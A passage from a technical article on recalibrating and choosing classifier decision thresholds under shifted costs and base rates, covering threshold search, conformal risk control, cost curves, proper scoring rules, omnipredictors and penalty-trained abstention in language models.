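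Keeping the same cutoff does not always do much harm, however. Iqbal and colleagues also set a confidence cutoff at which Jev would answer about 80% of the questions. Under moderate shifts, its error rate on the financial sentiment questions it answered rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%.

### Computing a threshold or searching for one

With calibrated and corrected probabilities, the new threshold is $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the cost ratio. Another method is to try every possible cutoff on labeled cases and keep the one with the lowest cost. This works even on uncalibrated scores. Systems such as the refusal markers described earlier require this second method, because the marker's probability is not the probability of misuse.

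Sheng and Ling (2006), in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, compared the formula with the search on 12 datasets of 155 to 3,772 cases. The search gave lower costs on nine datasets and the same cost on one. But they applied the formula directly to the outputs of decision trees, which are often poorly calibrated. Their result is a good reason not to use the formula on raw outputs, but it is weaker evidence about how the formula would perform after recalibration.

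scikit-learn's tutorial searches for a cutoff on the German credit data, with the original costs of 5 for lending to a defaulter and 1 for turning away a good applicant. The test set is a quarter of the data, or 250 applicants, 75 of them bad risks.

| Rule for turning applicants away | Cost on the test set |
|---|---|
| Default cutoff of 0.5 | 232 |
| Turn everyone away | 175 |
| Cutoff of 0.02, found by search | 134 |

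The default cutoff does worse than having no model and refusing every loan. The computed threshold would be one sixth, or about 0.17. A comment in the tutorial's code gives one fifth, but that is the ratio of the costs, not the threshold. The tutorial does not report the cost at the computed threshold. The gap between 0.17 and 0.02 suggests that the model's probabilities are too extreme, so that many applicants it scores as safe are not.

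Searching for a cutoff requires scores for cases the model has not seen. The tutorial's search used the same applicants as training and produced a cutoff of 0.28. The model had nearly memorized those applicants, so a wide range of cutoffs seemed to cost almost nothing. Sheng and Ling avoid this by cross-validation, splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. If two cutoffs tie for the lowest cost, they pick the one whose neighboring cutoffs also have low costs, because it is less sensitive to small changes.

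The formula itself uses no labels, and Platt scaling uses every labeled case to estimate only two numbers. A search for the lowest-cost cutoff depends heavily on the few positive cases near the cutoff, so it can be unreliable when there are few labels. With 100 labeled cases and a base rate of 5%, there are about five positives. If each miss costs 9, a single unusual case can move the lowest-cost cutoff a long way.

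A designer with few labels should apply a simple recalibration and then compute the threshold. With thousands of labels, searching over thresholds is safer because it works whatever the shape of the calibration curve. When both methods are possible, a large difference between the two thresholds suggests that the probabilities are wrong near the cutoff.

A cutoff found by search also depends on the base rate of the data searched. If the new setting has a different base rate, each case in the old data needs a weight before the search is rerun, equal to its class's share of cases in the new setting divided by its share in the old data. In the earlier example, each positive case would get a weight of 0.1 (5% divided by 50%) and each negative case a weight of 1.9 (95% divided by 50%).

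A third approach uses only the model's ranking of cases and flags a fixed share of them. It did best for the naive Bayes model in the table near the beginning, whose probabilities were poor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show its weakness with a model that ranks perfectly. If half the cases are positive, the best policy is to flag exactly that half, but a rule that sets the share from the costs would flag 90% of cases when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

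A related rule is to choose the threshold that flags the same share of cases as in the source setting. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* reports that this raised one model's F-score on the new scanner from 0.725 to 0.760, but lowered the F-score from 0.609 to 0.566 after the images were resampled so that only 20% of the cells were dividing. The rule can correct for a change in the distribution of the model's output scores, but it assumes the base rate is unchanged.

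### A limit on one kind of error

Some organizations cannot agree on costs but have a limit to respect, such as missing no more than 10% of tumors. Conformal risk control finds a cutoff for such a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from $n$ labeled cases and a loss that can never exceed $B$. They choose the least cautious cutoff at which the average loss $\hat{R}$ on those cases satisfies

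$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. The second term allows for the next case turning out as badly as possible.

With 99 labeled tumors and a limit of 10%, the cutoff can miss at most 9 of them. With 9 tumors, it can't miss any. With fewer than 9, no cutoff satisfies the formula, so the method uses the most cautious cutoff, which flags everything.

The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any model, however badly calibrated, but only on average over the samples of labeled cases that might have been drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the expected share of each polyp that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual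 splits must have exceeded the limit.

The method has two main assumptions. The first is exchangeability, meaning that the labeled cases and the new one could have arrived in any order without changing the probabilities. Labeled cases from another hospital usually violate this assumption, and the guarantee weakens as the two settings differ more. A designer who knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become can restore the guarantee by weighting the labeled cases to match. If the threshold is fitted only on tumors to limit the share missed, the guarantee also holds when the base rate changes, provided the tumors themselves look the same.

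The second assumption is that a more cautious cutoff never increases the loss. This holds for missed tumors but not for total cost. As the cutoff falls, misses decline and false alarms rise, so the total cost first goes down and then up. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the designer sets. They propose replacing the loss at each cutoff with the worst loss at that cutoff or any more cautious one. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no alarm, because the most cautious cutoff always gives a false alarm on a negative case.

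Two papers give guarantees for some losses that can both rise and fall as the cutoff increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the essential condition is stability, which roughly means that adding one labeled case barely changes the loss at the chosen cutoff. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives guarantees for finite samples.

Even a valid limit on missed positives does not give the lowest cost, because it does not take costs into account. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, a limit of 10% leads to a cutoff of 0.36 on the raw score. This cutoff produces 50 misses and about 2,245 false alarms, for a cost of about 2,700. The best cutoff costs 2,000, although it misses 27% of the positives. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the 10% limit would still give a cutoff of 0.36, but it would be too lax. The cost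 would be about 7,200, while the best cutoff would miss only 3% of the positives and cost about 5,800.

### Choosing a cutoff when the costs are uncertain

People who disagree about costs may still agree on a range, and a plot can show which cutoffs do well throughout it. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, explain the standard version. The horizontal axis is a number $z$ between 0 and 1 that combines costs and base rate:

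$$z = \frac{\pi\,C_{FN}}{\pi\,C_{FN} + (1-\pi)\,C_{FP}}.$$

For any fixed cutoff, the loss on this scale is $z$ times the share of positives missed plus $1-z$ times the share of negatives flagged. Plotted against $z$, this is a straight line from the false alarm rate at $z=0$ to the miss rate at $z=1$. Drawing one line per cutoff and following the lowest line at each $z$ gives the optimal cost curve, which shows the model's lowest possible loss.

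In the paper's small example, one cutoff catches all 11 positive cases but also flags 3 of the 4 negative ones. At $z = 0.8$ its loss is $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$. Another cutoff misses one positive and flags two negatives, for a loss of 0.17. When $z$ falls far enough, the second cutoff has the lower loss. Because $z$ depends on the product of the cost ratio and the prior odds, doubling either has the same effect, so a plot of loss against $z$ covers uncertainty about both.

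To choose a robust cutoff, a designer marks the plausible range of cost ratios and finds the cutoff whose line stays close to the optimal curve throughout it. Suppose the people in the earlier example agree only that a miss is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the cost per 10,000 cases.

| Cutoff on the raw score | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 20 | Largest excess over the best cutoff |
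|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (best for 5) | 1,380 | 2,300 | 4,150 | 1,060 |
| 0.62 | 1,570 | 2,140 | 3,270 | 190 |
| 0.49 (best for 20) | 1,950 | 2,330 | 3,090 | 570 |

A cutoff of 0.62 is never more than 190 above the lowest possible cost, so settling the ratio could save at most 190. The two extreme cutoffs are much riskier. Choosing the cutoff with the smallest worst-case excess is a judgment, and a group that considers the higher costs more likely should move the cutoff towards 0.49. If every cutoff were far above the lowest possible cost at one end of the range or the other, the group would have to settle the costs first. The decision curves that hospitals use show the same trade-off in terms of benefit.

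### Testing and monitoring the new cutoff

The last step before use is to check the cutoff on labeled target cases that had no role in choosing it. Moon's external threshold shows why, since it lost points when the correction came from a different set of questions. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a cutoff that was too cautious on new data. It was set so that about half of all images would pass a check on the model's certainty, but only 126 of 614 images from another dataset passed. After a further check, the system sent 84% of the images to a radiologist. It never dangerously suggested skipping a biopsy, but it suggested skipping one for only six images, so it would have saved very little work.

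A test set often contains a higher proportion of positive cases than real life, because otherwise it would have to be enormous to include enough of them. This is harmless if testers restore the true proportions when they count errors. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) did this for a competition to detect early cancer in the esophagus. About one test image in eight showed a lesion, but they resampled the images to a ratio of one to 100, which is closer to routine checkups. Several of the 11 teams' models discriminated well, but for most of them only a small share of the alarms was correct, because healthy images far outnumbered lesions.

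Once the cutoff is in use, the share of cases above it is the easiest thing to monitor. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. They prove that under their three conditions, the base rate has changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has. An ordinary statistical test on the predictions can therefore detect a change without labels. But an outbreak and a new X-ray machine can both change the predictions, so someone has to label some recent cases before adjusting the cutoff.

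Those labels must include cases below the cutoff, since the misses otherwise go unnoticed. In the example with a cutoff of 0.68, about 1.5% of the unflagged cases are positive. A random check of 200 of them would find three positives on average, which is too few to tell whether the miss rate has doubled. Almost 10% of cases just below the cutoff are positive, so checking those gives more information about whether the cutoff is in the right place. A smaller random sample of the rest is still needed to find positive cases that the model scores very low.

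## When a new threshold is not enough

A threshold can only separate cases with different scores. If a model gives the same score to a patient with a 60% risk and one with a 95% risk, every threshold puts them in the same group, and recalibration gives both the same new score. Whether a model scores such patients differently depends partly on the loss function used to train it.

### What the training loss preserves

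Support vector machines are classifiers that usually learn from the hinge loss, which is $\max(0, 1-ys)$ for an outcome $y$ of 1 or −1 and a score $s$. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is $1-0.2s$ for a case with a 60% chance of being positive and $1-0.9s$ for a case with a 95% chance. In both cases, the expected loss is lowest at a score of 1.

*Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) shows which probabilities different losses preserve, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The table gives the ideal scores under the hinge loss, its square, and a mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds hinge.

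| True probability | Hinge | Squared hinge | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The squared hinge preserves every probability, but the mixture preserves only those between 25% and 75%. A designer could therefore adapt a model trained with the mixture to a cost ratio of 2 by moving the threshold to 33%, but not to a cost ratio of 9, which requires a threshold of 10%.

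In return, the hinge loss lets the finished classifier discard many of its training examples and run faster. Among cases with a 10% chance of being positive, it has to keep about 20% with the hinge loss, 40% with the mixture and all of them with the squared hinge. With limited data, hinge-loss scores do vary and often rank cases usefully, but the loss gives no reason to trust them at probabilities far from 50%.

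### How a scoring rule weights the thresholds

Most models that output probabilities are trained with log loss or squared error. Both are proper scoring rules, so the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) showed that one method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions.

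Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, write the connection as a formula. Let a false alarm cost $c$ and a miss cost $1-c$, which makes the right threshold $c$. Let $L_c(y,q)$ be the cost to someone who acts when the stated probability $q$ is above $c$. Every proper scoring rule is then a weighted average of these costs over all thresholds:

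$$L(y,q) = \int_0^1 L_c(y,q)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) interpret the weights as a population of users with different payoffs who all rely on one public forecast.

Squared error gives every threshold a weight of 2. Suppose a model gives 70% to a case that turns out positive. Users with thresholds below 70% act and lose nothing, while a user with a higher threshold $c$ misses the case and loses $1-c$. Integrating $2(1-c)$ from 0.7 to 1 gives 0.09, which is the squared error, $0.3^2$.

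Log loss weights each threshold $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. In the loss implicit in boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, it counts about 127 times as much.

These weights make no difference to a model that can match the true probability everywhere. For any other model, they determine where it will be accurate. Take two equally large groups of cases and two imperfect models:

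| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in group 1 | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Probability in group 2 | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| Squared error above the minimum | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 |
| Log loss above the minimum | 0 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Squared error favors model A and log loss favors model B. At a threshold of 4%, model B leads to the right decision in both groups, while model A raises needless alarms throughout group 1. At a threshold of 47%, model A leads to the right decision in both groups, while model B misses the positives in group 2.

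A developer who knows the likely range of thresholds can give more weight to that range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends scoring rules that average only over that range. Buja and colleagues concentrate the weight around the intended threshold during training. They expect this to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, which cannot be accurate everywhere.

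### Models too simple for the problem

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, asked when moving the threshold is as good as training on the new costs. If the family of models contains the true probabilities, fitting by log loss finds them as the data grow, and the computed threshold is optimal for every cost ratio. Otherwise, the best model in the family can change with the costs.

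The example has two measurements and equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Positive cases vary more in the first measurement and negative cases more in the second. The model has to separate the positive cases from the negative ones with a straight line, although the ideal boundary is curved. With equal costs, the best line is a diagonal, and changing the threshold slides it sideways without turning it.

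When misses are very costly, the system should hold back only if a case is almost certainly negative, which requires a very high second measurement, so the best line is nearly horizontal. When false alarms are very costly, the system should act only if the first measurement is very high, so the best line is nearly vertical.

When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best-placed diagonal line costs only about 0.25% less than acting on every case, while a horizontal line costs about 5% less. Both savings are small because the two groups overlap so much, but the horizontal line saves almost 20 times as much as the diagonal.

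The simplest way to train on the target costs is to multiply each training example's log loss by the cost of getting that example wrong. Dmochowski and colleagues compared this with moving the threshold on loan records for 1,000 customers of a German bank. Moving the threshold earned an average of 3.0 marks per applicant, and weighting the examples earned 19.8. A loss that follows the actual costs more closely, but is harder to minimize, earned 21.2.

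Both differences from threshold moving were statistically significant in a test that counts how often one method beats the other. The average amounts are much less certain, with standard errors of 12 to 18 marks, so the bank could not rely on earning an extra 17 marks per loan.

On other data, training on the costs helped little when there were only 306 or 748 cases, but the closer-fitting loss brought a clear gain on two datasets with about 19,000 and 33,000 cases. When costly cases are rare, weighting can let a handful of them dominate the fit. A developer with a lot of data could also choose a more flexible model, such as a neural network, and go back to moving the threshold. A developer with little data may have to keep the simple model and refit it whenever the costs change.

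### One predictor for many cost ratios

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train once and still do well under costs set later, even if the comparison models are too simple to represent the true probabilities. Its example has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0.1 and 1, and the chance of a positive case is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. With equal costs, the best rule is to act when $x_1-x_2$ is above zero.

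Someone who keeps only the score $x_1-x_2$ cannot adapt it to other costs. A case with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.5$ has a 17% chance of being positive, and one with $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=1.0$ has a 37.5% chance, but both have a score of −0.4. If the new costs justify acting only when the probability is above 25%, one should act only on the second case. Platt scaling and isotonic regression would give both cases the same probability because they use only the score.

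An omnipredictor is a predictor $f$ that works for a whole family of losses and a chosen class $\mathcal{C}$ of comparison models. For every loss $\ell$ in the family, there is a simple function $k$ of the prediction such that

$$\text{expected loss of } k(f(x)) \;\le\; \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\,\text{expected loss of } c(x) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small error. For a yes-or-no decision, $k$ is essentially the threshold computed from the costs. Nobody has to look at the training data again when the costs change.

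Ordinary calibration is not enough for this, because a score of 25% can be right on average even when the cases that receive it have very different risks. Gopalan and colleagues require multicalibration with respect to $\mathcal{C}$. In their version, among cases with the same prediction, the output of any comparison model must have almost no correlation with the outcome. The score $x_1-x_2$ fails because $x_1$ still predicts the outcome among cases that score −0.4. The training procedure checks for leftover correlations, splits any group that has one, and repeats until none remain.

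The cases with a prediction of 30% illustrate why this suffices. Among them, no comparison model's output correlates with the outcome, so each model's average output is about the same for positive cases as for negative ones. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), replacing a model's varying outputs with their average raises the expected loss by very little, if at all. The model therefore does hardly better than one fixed action for the whole group, and the best fixed action is the one the threshold formula gives for 30%.

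The result covers convex losses that do not change too steeply, including those with any fixed costs for misses and false alarms. It extends to weighted sums of a few comparison models, but not to yes-or-no rules made by applying cutoffs to those models. A developer who wants to compete with such rules has to include them in $\mathcal{C}$ from the start.

Training also requires a learner that can find a rule slightly better than guessing whenever $\mathcal{C}$ contains a reasonably good one. The guarantee holds only relative to $\mathcal{C}$ and only in the population that supplied the data. If none of the comparison models in $\mathcal{C}$ can detect early sepsis, an omnipredictor may not detect it either.

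Multicalibration needs many labeled cases, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring slower-growing factors (Noarov and Roth, 2026, *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*). A more direct route to omniprediction needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many cases with multicalibration and 100 times as many with the direct route.

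Earlier methods that reached these rates had to randomize their predictions, so two identical patients could get different risk estimates. Noarov and Roth prove that a predictor without randomness can reach the same rates.

### Language models trained for one penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) compares three ways of adapting language models to a higher penalty for errors: stating the penalty in the prompt, applying an external threshold, and training a separate model for each penalty.

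In one test, 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,273 medical exam questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The prompt stated either no penalty for a wrong answer or a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. In about 70,000 replies, no model ever chose "I don't know", although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 25 points, even a model with a 6% error rate loses more points than it earns from correct answers.

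The format did not prevent GPT-4o from abstaining. On graduate-level science questions with the same fifth option, its abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100, but that is still far too low for a threshold of 99%.

Mohamadi and colleagues then used Reinforced Hesitation to train a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty on hard mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained another copy to state a calibrated confidence with each answer and applied the external threshold that matched each penalty. The table shows correct and wrong answers per 100 questions.

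| Penalty (threshold) | External threshold, correct / wrong | Model trained for the penalty, correct / wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 88.7 / 11.3 | 88.5 / 11.4 | −0.3 |
| 1 (50%) | 87.3 / 7.4 | 87.6 / 6.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 (67%) | 80.9 / 5.8 | 85.8 / 6.1 | +4.4 |
| 5 (83%) | 80.9 / 5.8 | 81.8 / 5.2 | +4.0 |
| 10 (91%) | 42.7 / 2.6 | 62.9 / 2.8 | +18.6 |

At a penalty of 10, the specially trained model gives 20 more correct answers per 100 questions with almost the same number of errors. The two methods should make the same decisions if the confidence is calibrated and the answers are the same. So either the stated confidence was unreliable near the cutoff, or training with the penalty changed the answers.

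The table suggests that unreliable confidence is part of the cause. The results at 67% and 83% are nearly identical, which means the model hardly ever stated a confidence between those values. At a penalty of 10, the computed cutoff of 91% earned 16.7 points per 100 questions, while the specially trained model earned about 35. Keeping the cutoff at 83% would have earned 22.9, so the bad threshold accounts for about a third of the gap between the two. A search over cutoffs might have closed more of it.

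Training a model with a penalty for errors cannot teach it facts it doesn't know. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on medical questions and tested it on the exam set. Without a penalty, it answered every question and got 52.5% right, which would score −185 points per 100 questions if each error lost 5 points. The version trained with that penalty answered only 5.6% of the questions, got 86% of those right and scored about 0.8 points per 100 questions. Nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining. At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 99.5% of the questions.

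Each of these small medical models took 22 to 33 GPU-hours to train, so keeping several is practical at that size. A single model given the penalty in its prompt would be more convenient, but it responded only weakly to the penalty, as in Moon's and Terven's experiments. Over the full range of penalties, its abstention rate rose by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

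### A test for missing information

A practitioner with labeled cases from the target setting can test whether the problem is the threshold or the score. They should set aside some cases for the final comparison and use the rest to refit the cutoff on the old score and to train a new scorer on the original inputs plus the old score. On the cases set aside, they then compare the average costs of the refitted cutoff, the new scorer, the current cutoff, and the better of always acting and never acting.

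| Result | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the cutoff brings the cost down to about that of the new scorer | Bad threshold | Keep the model and change the cutoff |
| The new scorer costs clearly less than the refitted cutoff | The inputs contain information that the score has lost | Use the new scorer or retrain on the target costs |
| Neither beats the policy without a model | The inputs lack the information, or there are too few labels | Collect other data or leave the decision to people |

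Terven and colleagues ran much the same comparison on TriviaQA with the trained judge described earlier. They also used the judge's 8,000 graded training answers to refit a curve on the model's original confidence. Refitting left the average score at 0.024 points per question, the same as after an earlier calibration, while the judge raised it to 0.042.

The judge also ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, up from 78%. So the graded answers helped only a scorer that could look at the answers again, which means the original confidence had lost information.

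The judge's small loss on NQ-Open, however, was at least partly due to the threshold. With the cutoff for 65% confidence, the judge accepted 14.7% of the answers, but only 54% of those were right. With the cutoff for 85%, it accepted 4.3%, of which 66% were right. Using the stricter cutoff when 65% was required would therefore have reduced the loss to roughly zero.

A quicker check, which needs no new model, is to take cases with scores near the cutoff and compare the share of positives between groups, such as hospital wards or types of question. Suppose 10% of these cases are positive overall, but 3% on one ward and 25% on another. Then the ward carries information that the score lacks, and a shared cutoff will be wrong for both wards. This check tests the multicalibration condition by hand for a few groups.

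With a small sample, a practitioner can mistake a bad threshold for missing information, or missing information for a bad threshold. Ten positives, for example, are too few to train a new scorer or to compare wards. If the new scorer fails, the practitioner can train it on half of the labels, then on all of them, and compare the costs. A lower cost with all the labels suggests that more labels would help, while a similar cost suggests that the inputs or the kind of scorer are limiting performance.
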